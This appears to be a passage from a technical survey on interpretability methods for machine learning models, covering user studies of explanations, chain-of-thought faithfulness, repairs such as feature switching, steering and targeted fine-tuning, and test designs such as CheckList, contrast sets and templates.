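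A model that explains another system's decisions may also be uncritical. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) asked three language models to explain wrong actions by a program that adjusted electricity generation. The models justified the actions in 16, 16 and 19 of 20 cases, although the prompt implied that the actions were right.

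### What people notice

A method can highlight the right cue and still fail if its reader doesn't notice or draws the wrong conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". Some participants had a warning about possible misleading cues and others did not. These were the median ratings:

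| Shown with the predictions | Normal network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the flawed network. They are right, since a median rating of 3 is neutral. But people shown heat maps or TCAV rated the flawed network a point lower than the normal one, so these explanations seem to have raised some doubt. Influential training pictures made people equally doubtful about both networks, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning gave the flawed network a median rating below 3.

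Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding more directly. They recruited 1,150 people online and asked them to predict a network's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Each person studied five pictures with the network's answers, predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this twice with more pictures. Some people saw heat maps while they studied, but nobody saw them during the tests, so a heat map couldn't reveal the answer.

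Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants after screening. In the first, the network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, the network sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, a standard network confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its answers were wrong. For each task, the table shows how often people correctly predicted the network's answer when shown the heat-map method with the best overall score for that task (two methods tied on leaves).

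| Task | No heat maps, after 5 pictures | No heat maps, after 15 | Heat maps, after 5 | Heat maps, after 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 55.7% | 62.9% | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Leaves | 70.1% | 78.6% | 83.0% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 58.8% | 61.7% | 58.2% |

Heat maps helped a lot on the first two tasks. But none of the six methods gave a significant improvement on the fox task, where people had to understand real errors. Yin and Neubig's study of GPT-2 had a similar result. Even with contrastive explanations, students could barely predict the model's choices on the examples it got wrong.

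Colin and colleagues think the problem is that a heat map shows which part of an image a network used, but not what about that part mattered. People understand immediately if the map highlights snow, but if it highlights the ears of both foxes, they still don't know which ear shape indicates a red fox. In support of this, they found that heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But with only three tasks, it is hard to tell whether this or some other difference between the tasks explains the result.

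They also found that standard faithfulness scores did not predict which methods helped people. Improving those scores may therefore make an explanation more accurate without making it more useful.

### More examples and confidence scores

An explanation takes time to compute and read, so it should help more than simpler aids, such as showing people more examples of the model's answers. Colin and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. On the huskies and the leaves, people who had studied five pictures with heat maps predicted the network's answers better than people who had studied fifteen without them. On the foxes, neither heat maps nor more pictures helped.

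Well-chosen examples may be a stronger alternative. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 user study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which heat maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures. Similarly, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that a simple similarity search made the word-overlap shortcut easier to see than an influence method did.

Another alternative to an explanation is the model's confidence in its answer. Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Colin and colleagues gave any group a confidence score instead, so their results can't show which is better. The two probably help with different failures. A low score may warn users about a hard case such as the foxes, but a model that relies on a shortcut can be very confident. Feng and colleagues' model became more confident when they reduced a question about Tesla to the word "did".

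When someone already suspects that a cue influences a model's answers, the best alternative to using an explanation is to change the cue and compare the answers. Young asked each question with and without the hint, and so identified the influenced answers without reading any reasoning. Explanations are needed mainly for cues that nobody suspects, and Adebayo and colleagues found them weakest for those cues.

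### Whether planted flaws are too easy

Planted flaws are usually simpler than natural ones. A planted token determines the label by itself, always looks the same and sits in one place, while a natural shortcut may be a weak tendency spread over many words that are also real evidence. Explanation methods should therefore look better in these tests than they are in practice. Finding a planted flaw is only a minimum requirement for a method, and missing an obvious one counts heavily against it.

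The results mostly agree with this. Precision tended to fall when Bastings and colleagues moved from one token to two or from short texts to long ones, and Adebayo and colleagues' methods worked better on a visible tag than on a blur. Colin and colleagues' heat maps helped with a network whose bias the researchers had created, but not with errors on foxes that had arisen naturally.

Some natural shortcuts are simple, though. Ratings such as "4/10" are a natural cue in film reviews, and Eshuijs and colleagues report that their method identified them better than LIME or integrated gradients did. A planted flaw can also be harder to find than a natural one. Those actor names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, while a natural cue may recur in thousands of examples. Invented tokens are also unlike anything else in the data, so a model may process them in unusual ways that make a method's explanations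 misleading. Bastings and colleagues reduced this risk for the two-token rules by also inserting single tokens into ordinary texts.

Tests that use hints probably overestimate how faithful written reasoning is. A hint is text in the prompt, so the model can mention it, and Young's explicit wording made that easier. Many natural errors have causes that don't appear in the prompt. For example, nothing in a prompt about a list of eleven items tells Qwen to prefer even numbers, so to be faithful, its reasoning would have to mention a habit left over from training.

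*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints. It looks for contradictions, such as a model using different strategies to justify giving the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers. Reasoning models did better than other models but still produced some unfaithful reasoning. Such a contradiction shows that at least one of the explanations can't be trusted but, unlike a planted hint, it doesn't show what caused the answer.

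## From diagnosis to a better model

Developers want a diagnosis to tell them what to change. The causes of failure described so far suggest different repairs:

| Cause of the failure | Repair it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on a shortcut | Change the training data, or penalise use of the cue during training | BERT got nearly all of HANS right after training on similar pairs |
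| The model lacks the information | Train it more, or change its architecture | Multiplying long numbers |
| The information is there but doesn't reach the output | Change internal states or a few weights, reword the prompt, or have the model write out intermediate steps | Qwen 32B counted lists of different words almost perfectly once it listed the items first |

A good diagnosis also lets researchers predict which repairs will fail. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter model that assigned an average probability of only 0.0009 to the marker that opens a tool call, and concluded that the model had never properly learned the format. If so, training on more examples from one narrow context should do little, while training on examples from varied contexts, with larger training steps, might work. After one round of training, the model reproduced four out of four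 completions exactly. The paper doesn't count this as a success, because those completions were in the training data and the model may have memorised them.

Even a repair that works on new examples doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a transformer that had learned to multiply and found that it connected digits far apart in the two numbers. Standard training doesn't encourage such connections, so the paper's repair changes training to encourage them. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits are far apart only because we write numbers in a row. If the products of the digits are arranged in a grid instead, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The paper argues that writing out intermediate steps is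 only partly effective because it leaves the numbers in a row.

*EvalRx* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses and repairs models automatically. On a word-sorting task, its tests supported the hypothesis that the model repeated or miscopied words, and a prompt requiring strict copying helped. On another benchmark, MMAU, the system found a change that helped without confirming the cause of the problem. Its tests refuted one hypothesis and left two undecided.

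### How people correct a model through its explanations

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies in which people used explanations to repair language-processing models. First, a person sees an explanation and gives feedback on it. The developer or a program then uses the feedback to update the model, and the cycle can start again with explanations of the updated model.

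One of the 15 studies, from 2016, used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. Crowdworkers saw which words had driven a classifier's answers on ten examples and marked the words that shouldn't have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier generalised better after each round.

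Developers can use the feedback in three ways:

- They can adjust the model's parameters directly. This is fast but only practical for simple models in which, for example, each word has its own weight.
- They can improve the training data, by deleting words, adding examples or correcting labels. An influence function can help choose which labels to check.
- They can change the training process, for example by adding a penalty for relying on the wrong words.

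The survey found no study that tested which of these works best for which task or model. Thirteen of the 15 studies repaired text classifiers, only two used pretrained transformers such as BERT, and four simulated the human feedback.

In practice, people giving feedback on a model tend to comment on the few words that surprise them most and ignore the rest, and non-experts are bad at adjusting numerical weights. Corrections that each improve one prediction can together make the model worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend combining feedback from several people and showing them how the model changes.

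A person can't sensibly edit a large language model's weights or check every explanation. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes giving that work to an AI agent. A doctor would correct a model's answer in ordinary language, and the agent would turn the correction into a hypothesis about the model's internals, then choose a tool to test and edit those internals. This is still a research plan, and the agent's hypothesis could be wrong even when the doctor's correction is right.

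### Switching off learned features

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people judge what a network had learned instead of its individual answers. The researchers used convolutional networks, an older design that detects short phrases, with 30 features each. For each feature, they made a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it, with larger type for stronger activation. Ten crowdworkers then said which class the phrases fitted, if any. If the majority's choice differed from the class that the network used the feature for, the researchers switched the feature off.

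The network's last step with the switches added is

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

f holds the 30 activations, W holds the weight of each feature for each class, and b holds one constant per class. Softmax turns logits into probabilities. Q starts as a table of ones the same size as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero removes that feature's effect on every class. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 for "atheism" adds 1 to the "atheism" logit before the change and 0 afterwards. The researchers then retrained W and b on the original data and left the feature detectors unchanged.

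In one experiment, networks learned to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups. Many features for atheism responded to the names of people who posted there, such as Keith and Gregg. Researchers used the crowdworkers' answers to choose which features to switch off, about 14 of the 30. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other posts from 20 Newsgroups, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. We would expect this from removing a shortcut, because the names helped only within the newsgroups.

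Removing features might also help a network generalise regardless of which ones are removed. The researchers' first experiment gives some evidence against this. Switching off the ten features that workers rated worst slightly improved a classifier of restaurant reviews, while switching off any other ten made it worse. On product reviews, however, switching off even the worst-rated ten slightly reduced performance.

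The researchers also tried to reduce gender bias in networks that used biographies to tell surgeons from nurses. They measured how far the error rates for men and women departed from the overall rate. Switching off about 11 features lowered this gap from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives.

The same procedure increased bias on abusive language. It switched off 12 features based on the crowdworkers' answers. Workers had reasonably called many of the remaining features relevant because they mixed gender with abuse, as in "these girls are terrible". One annotator then switched off every feature with prominent gender words, 18 out of 30. This reduced most of the bias measures but lowered F1 by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on another.

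One obstacle is that the features have mixed meanings, which researchers try to separate with sparse autoencoders. Another is the number of features. Ten people can judge 30 word clouds, but BERT has 768 features in its final vector alone.

### Training a model to ignore marked words

A penalty during training can discourage a model from using a cue without removing a whole feature. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed this loss:

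L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where ŷ is the model's probability for class k on example n, and y is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The third term keeps the parameters θ small.

The middle term contains the feedback. A is 1 wherever a person has marked part d of input n as irrelevant, and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how strongly the model's log probabilities change with that part, so the penalty applies only when the model is sensitive to something it should ignore. With λ₁ = 1,000, a derivative of 0.02 adds 0.4 to the loss, and halving the derivative reduces the penalty to 0.1.

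Developers normally choose a setting such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data. That doesn't work if the held-out data contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal.

They tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square indicated the digit, and the network got 99.6% right. With random shades, it got 55%. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, the network did about as well as one trained on ordinary digits, which got 96%. The penalty also worked on a table of medical measurements with columns of flower measurements added as a decoy.

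The 2017 paper includes no test of the penalty on text from other sources. It uses 20 Newsgroups, but only to compare gradients with LIME and to search for alternative classifiers that rely on different words. Accuracy on the test posts was unstable during that search. FIND, by contrast, was tested on text from another source, a set of religious web pages.

The penalty is also limited because gradients describe only the effects of small changes to the input. A model trained with it may still change its answer when someone deletes a marked word, so the developer still has to change the cue and compare the answers.

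Later studies tested related methods on other datasets. *ER-Test* (2022), which covered two tasks and six datasets, found that matching a model's word scores to people's had little effect on familiar data but could produce large gains on unfamiliar data. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes more mixed results. One study it reviews found less gender bias in hate-speech detection and better results across domains, but a 2025 study found that guidance from marked words did not necessarily help outside the original domain.

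Written explanations have given similarly mixed results. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that models trained with explanations did better on unseen tasks than models trained on labels alone. But Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that explanations sometimes lowered performance.

These methods also take more human work. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, cite a study in which marking the important words took annotators twice as long as giving a label. In the time it takes to mark 1,000 examples, annotators could therefore label about 2,000, so marking is worthwhile only if it improves the model more than those extra labels would. Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that compared the methods with each other.

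### Steering models towards medical hazards they missed

If a model already has the information it needs, changing its internal states might be enough to fix its mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage, where a model has to notice when a patient's message describes something dangerous. They used 400 cases, 144 with a hazard and 256 harmless.

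They used two models. Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down, and it caught 51 of the 144 hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, caught 65. The researchers then tried four methods of catching more:

- Concept steering set the 20 concepts most associated with a hazard to chosen values in Steerling.
- Sparse autoencoder steering set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level on the hazards that Qwen had caught.
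- The logit lens led the researchers to layer 22, where they pushed Qwen's internal vector from the average for missed hazards towards the average for caught ones. They call this activation patching, although it adds a direction instead of copying a state from another run.
- Linear probes led them to layer 23, where they added a direction calculated in the same way, which they call a truthfulness separator vector.

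For both of the last two methods the change is

new vector = h + α × (mean for caught hazards − mean for missed hazards) / length of that difference

where h is the vector at the last token and α is the strength. The table shows how many missed hazards each method caught and how many caught hazards it lost. The concept results cover only the 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost | Net change |
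|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, best setting | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

In the best case, Qwen detected 19 new hazards and lost 4 it had detected before, which raised its total from 65 to 80 of the 144 (45% to 56%) and left 64 undetected.

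Whether this is an improvement depends on false alarms, and Basu and colleagues don't report how many occurred in any steered run. Before steering, Qwen raised 40 false alarms on the 256 harmless cases. The direction came only from cases with hazards, so it may just make Qwen more likely to recommend urgent care to anyone. If steering caused false alarms in a tenth of the 216 harmless cases that Qwen had cleared, it would add about 22 false alarms while catching 15 more hazards.

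The researchers also have no random control at strength 10, because they ran out of computing time. At strength 1, a random direction in layer 23 corrected 7 hazards and lost 7, much like the chosen direction. At strength 5, the random direction corrected 3 and lost 9, a net loss of 6, while the chosen direction gained 10. The chosen direction therefore probably does more than disturb the model, but nobody has shown how much more it does at strength 10, which gave the best result.

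Two details make the gain of 15 uncertain. The researchers tested the direction on the same 144 hazards they used to calculate it. They also sampled Qwen's original answers at random but always took the most probable token in the runs at layers 22 and 23, and this difference can change an answer even without steering.

The scoring was also flawed. A program decided whether Qwen had caught a hazard by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it did not count advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When a better program did the scoring, the unsteered Qwen caught 105 of the 144 hazards. About 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards were probably not missed, and some of the 19 corrections may only be changes of wording. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered runs equally, but it still matters if steering changes how the model phrases its advice.

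### What the probe knew about the hazards

In their main comparison, Basu and colleagues subtract the model's hazard detection rate of 45.1% from a probe's AUROC of 98.2%. They report the difference, 53 percentage points, as the gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior.

AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the GPT-2 audit, shows how well the probe ranks hazards above harmless cases, while the 45.1% is the share of hazards the model flags at its existing level of caution. Two models could rank the cases equally well but flag very different shares of the hazards if one were more cautious than the other. The fair comparison is therefore the share of hazards the probe catches when it raises as many false alarms as Qwen does, 40 out of 256.

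The paper doesn't report what share of the hazards the probe caught, but the probe's accuracy sets a minimum. The probe got 96.25% of the 400 cases right, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%. The gap in detection is therefore at least 44 points with the original scoring and at least 16 with the better program.

It is less clear that the probe was reading the model's knowledge of danger. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases and the other 200 were real patient messages:

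| Source | Hazards | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a doctor | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

Labeling every doctor-written case a hazard, regardless of content, would catch 132 of 144 hazards (91.7%) and wrongly flag 68 of 256 harmless cases (26.6%). This rule would classify 80% of the cases correctly and have an AUROC of (1 + 0.917 − 0.266) / 2 = 0.83. A probe could easily pick up the difference in style between the doctors' invented cases and real messages.

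The source alone can't explain an AUROC of 98.2%, so the probe must also have separated hazards from harmless cases within at least one source. But the AUROC was already 96.4% at the first layer, where the model has done little with the text beyond looking up its words. The probe may therefore have relied mostly on vocabulary, such as the names of drugs and symptoms. Basu and colleagues could test this by training the probe on the doctor's cases and testing it on the real messages, though with only 12 real hazards the result would be rough.

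The autoencoder test is even weaker. Basu and colleagues trained the autoencoder themselves on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. On average 1,455 features (9%) were active at once, so it was hardly sparse and its features may not correspond to clear concepts. No answers changed under any setting, even with random features. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. But replacing a layer's vector with an imperfect copy should normally change at least a few of several hundred answers, so it could also be that the change never took effect.

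The paper's subtitle says that these methods "cannot correct language model errors". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that four versions of them did little for two fairly small models on one set of cases. The paper's practical suggestion is better supported. If a probe can identify dangerous messages, it can flag them for a person to read without anyone having to steer the model.

Other work suggests that steering usually corrects only a minority of errors. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studied models that change their answer when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Steering recovered 12.2% of the failures in Llama-3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. The paper had predicted that Llama-3 would be the easiest to repair because its failures came from a few layers, and retraining three of those layers recovered 11.3%. Editing single MLP blocks in Qwen made results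 slightly worse (−1.1%) and often produced garbled text. With only three models, the order could be a coincidence, and most failures remained even in Llama-3. A repair that works in one model may also fail in another, as the counting fix helped some answers in Qwen but hardly any in Gemma.

### Repairs compared with ordinary fine-tuning

Some recent repairs that change the weights have done much better. The easy alternative to all of them is to fine-tune the model on the questions it got wrong, with correct answers added, which requires no explanation of the errors. Showing that a diagnosis adds something requires comparing a repair based on it with this alternative. Both have to start from the same model and the same failed questions, use the same amount of computing and human time, including the time spent on the diagnosis, and have their settings chosen with equal care. The test should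 use new questions and count answers that were right before and are now wrong.

Even then, the version based on the diagnosis may perform better only because it changes fewer weights or is trained on more relevant data. Ruling this out requires a third version that changes the same number of weights or uses the same amount of data, with those weights or data chosen without the diagnosis.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, looked for the parts of a model that cause its errors and retrained only those. They gave each output of the matrices in the MLP blocks a switch and looked for a small set that corrects wrong answers when switched off and leaves right ones alone:

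1. They trained the switches to make corrected answers more probable, without changing the model's weights.
2. They let the model with some outputs switched off answer each failed question several times, and rewarded the switch settings that led to better answers.
3. They switched outputs back on wherever this did no harm, which left about 1.4% of them off.
4. They removed the switches and fine-tuned only the weights behind that 1.4%, using the corrected answers.

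On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, this raised Qwen3-8B from 80% to 91%. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, reached 88%, so the diagnosis accounts for at most 3 of the 11 points gained. Across all the repairs, the models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance on eight other benchmarks.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the repair raised the score from 73% to 77%, while LoRA lowered it to 50%. The 4-point gain over the unchanged model is a more useful figure than the 27-point lead over LoRA. Fine-tuning that makes a model 23 points worse was probably badly set up, and any developer would have thrown the result away.

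The comparison also favors RESCUE because its search samples many extra answers and uses an outside evaluator to judge their reasoning, while ordinary fine-tuning gets neither. Fine-tuning a random 1.4% with the same budget would test whether the located 1.4% matters. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) takes the opposite approach, finding and strengthening components that already support the right answer. Running both methods on the same set of errors would be a good test of whether either has found the cause.

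A diagnosis can also guide the choice of training data. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) found phrases that tend to appear when a model is about to fail at reinforcement learning, then searched the model's original training text for passages containing them and trained the model on those passages. The paper also ran the necessary control, training on 35 million tokens from a general collection of good mathematical text, which worked as well on GSM8K as the targeted passages. For that benchmark, the model seems to have needed more mathematics, and using the diagnosis to select text gave no measurable benefit. The paper acknowledges that the phrases accompany failures but don't cause them.

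*LegendBench* (2026) had a more favourable result. It tests how models use legends, the keys that explain the colours and symbols in a figure. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on questions from its weakest areas produced a larger gain than fine-tuning it on randomly chosen questions from the same benchmark, with the same training budget and test questions. This is close to the comparison that the other repairs need. However, the researchers identified the weak areas from the model's scores on different kinds of question, without looking inside the network.

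## From diagnosis to better tests

Even when nobody can repair a model, testers can use a diagnosis to decide which examples to write. McCoy and colleagues wrote HANS this way after suspecting that models relied on word overlap. A tester can do the same with the film-review model that seemed to give "not" too little weight. All the numbers for that model below are invented.

### From a suspected cause to a score

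The tester first turns the suspicion into a rule that predicts the model's answers: the model goes by words such as "good" and "dull" and ignores a "not" in front of them. The tester then writes reviews on which this rule and the correct reading give different answers, such as "Not a good film". They also need controls such as "a good film", on which both give the same answer. If the model got those wrong too, the problem would have little to do with "not".

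Suppose the tester writes 200 reviews of each kind below, then gives all 1,000 to the model and to a group of people:

| Kind of review | Right answer | Answer if "not" is ignored | Model right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a good film" | positive | positive | 97% | 98% |
| "a dull film" | negative | negative | 95% | 97% |
| "not a good film" | negative | positive | 31% | 95% |
| "not a dull film" | positive | negative | 38% | 91% |
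| "not only a good film but a moving one" | positive | positive | 94% | 95% |

The last row tests a rival explanation. If the word "not" simply confused the model, accuracy would also drop there, and it hardly does.

A model that always ignored "not" would get "not a good film" right only when it misjudged "good", which is about 3% of the time. This model gets 31% right. If it ignores "not" in a share s of these reviews and reads the rest as well as it reads "a good film", then

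0.31 = 0.03 × s + 0.97 × (1 − s)

which gives s = 0.70. So the rule describes about 70% of the cases, and the tester can look for what distinguishes them from the other 30%.

The tester should report the score on negated reviews separately, because the model's failures on them would lower its overall score on an ordinary test only slightly. If 5% of the reviews in that test contained a "not" that reverses the meaning, the model would score about 93% overall and people about 97%. On the negated reviews alone, the model scores 34.5% and people score 93%.

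These scores show that the model fails on negated reviews, but the cause needs its own test. If the model ignores "not", deleting the word should barely change its output. If the model also fails on "never" and "hardly", the problem is negation in general.

### CheckList, contrast sets and templates

Testers could write such examples long before they could look inside a model. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, which borrows its approach from software testing. A tester lists the abilities a model should have, such as handling negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, like the negated reviews. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city, and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer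 in a known direction. For example, adding "I hated it" to a review shouldn't make the model rate it as more positive. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

An invariance test needs no answer key, but the tester has to be sure that the change to the problem doesn't affect the answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) proves this symbolically for each edit to its physics problems. It measures how the model's confidence shifts between equivalent problems, so it can detect sensitivity to an irrelevant detail even when every answer is right.

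Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in the same year. An expert slightly edits an existing test question, usually in a way that changes the right answer, for example by turning "a good film" into "not a good film". A model that overlooks the edit repeats its old answer and gets the new question wrong. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions than on the originals.

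*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar idea to check written reasoning. If a solution describes the right procedure, that procedure should also give the right answer when the question changes. Among 1,500 solutions to school maths problems, correct ones predicted the new answer 77.9% of the time and wrong ones 7.2%. When a changed question supported a solution, the probability that the solution was correct rose from 31.6% to 60.6%. A failed check was weaker evidence, because 45.5% of correct solutions failed too.

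Templates let a program write the variants. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues took questions from GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, and replaced the names and numbers with slots. A program fills the slots and calculates the new answer. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes accuracy drops of more than 60% from inserted clauses or new values. The largest drops came from adding a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't, while changing only the numbers lowered accuracy much less.

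Accuracy also fell only slightly in later tests with new numbers. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), refilling GSM8K templates lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5, 0.7 for Llama 3.1 and 1.8 for Gemma 3. Even a small drop is hard to interpret if the new numbers are larger, because the arithmetic is then harder for people too.

None of the three designs strictly needs an explanation of the model, but an explanation can make each of them more useful:

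| Design | What it can find without an explanation | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| CheckList | Failures in abilities the tester thought to list | An ability or cue missing from the list |
| Contrast sets | Answers that stay the same when they should change | Which word to edit |
| Templates | Answers that depend on names, numbers or added clauses | Which part of the question to turn into a slot |

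The template was enough to test GPT-2's trouble with "the keys". An explanation matters more when a model relies on a cue that nobody would think to vary, such as the metal token on a hospital's X-rays.

### Predicting from the inside which answers will hold up

Testers can't write every variant, so some researchers try to predict from a model's internal states how it will behave on unfamiliar questions. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. One task is to decide whether an item's price falls between two given amounts. Earlier research had found that a model can solve it by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results.

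Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes these intermediate results when a prompt looks different:

1. Find the part of the residual stream that holds an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the new prompt and save that part.
3. Copy it into the model's runs on several prompts that it has already answered correctly, and leave everything else in those runs unchanged.
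4. Count how often the output matches the answer that the copied result implies.

If 18 of 20 outputs match, the score is 0.9, and the answer to the new prompt is probably right. If the new prompt disrupted the comparison, the copied part will carry a faulty result and fewer outputs will match. This is a new use of activation patching, because the aim is to predict an error rather than explain one.

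Huang and colleagues changed the prompts in ways that lowered the model's accuracy, then tested how well each method separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, for one change per task. It shows the best of four confidence scores and the better of two versions of counterfactual simulation.

| Task and change | Model accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
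|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within limits, new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, greater length | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

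Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 changed settings, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. Its advantage was smaller on unchanged prompts, where a probe reached 0.955 on the price task and counterfactual simulation reached 0.907.

The method works only where the mechanism is known. Questions about international law and abstract algebra share little except the multiple-choice format, and the method did no better than confidence scores on unchanged exam questions.

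Many of the changes also leave the right answer as it was. A tester who has the original question could ask the model both versions and see whether the answers agree, without looking inside the model. Huang and colleagues compare their method with confidence scores and probes, but not with this check. Their method makes more sense for a user's question, which has no original version to compare it with.

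In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) predicted how models would behave on unfamiliar inputs without running them on those inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. One possible rule for accepting a string requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and another also requires proper nesting. Each training string satisfied both rules or neither. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule, because it has two brackets of each kind but its third bracket closes nothing.

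All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On strings like "())(", some counted brackets and others applied the nesting rule. A few used only the first bracket, but this didn't visibly affect their scores on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues used a model's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would apply to unfamiliar ones. Models with a head whose attention marked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones usually applied the nesting rule. A similar pattern was a good predictor in 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions.

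The researchers then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier brackets. Models with one kind of head got worse at applying the nesting rule, as we would expect. But models with the other, more common kind got better at it, so that kind of attention had interfered with the rule even though its presence predicted that a model would apply it.

This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues, who found that the internal states that cause an answer are the most reliable predictors. But they judged individual answers from one model, while Li and colleagues compared many models trained on the same task. Across such a group, a side effect of learning a rule can be as good a sign of that rule as the mechanism that carries it out. It would be hard to learn what such a sign means for a commercial model, since nobody can afford to train 270 versions of one. But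 a sign doesn't have to be a cause to help testers choose questions. If it suggests that a model only counts brackets, they can check by testing it on "())(".

Other work from 2026 shows that such predictions stay accurate under some changes in the test problems but not others. In *Auditing the Judge*, a probe predicted whether an answer was right, and its AUC shifted by at most 0.03 on refilled GSM8K templates. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* found that internal signals of mathematical errors transferred between problem categories but not between datasets.

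Detecting an error is also different from predicting its effect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) planted errors in the text that five models were reasoning from. A probe detected these errors almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98, but couldn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

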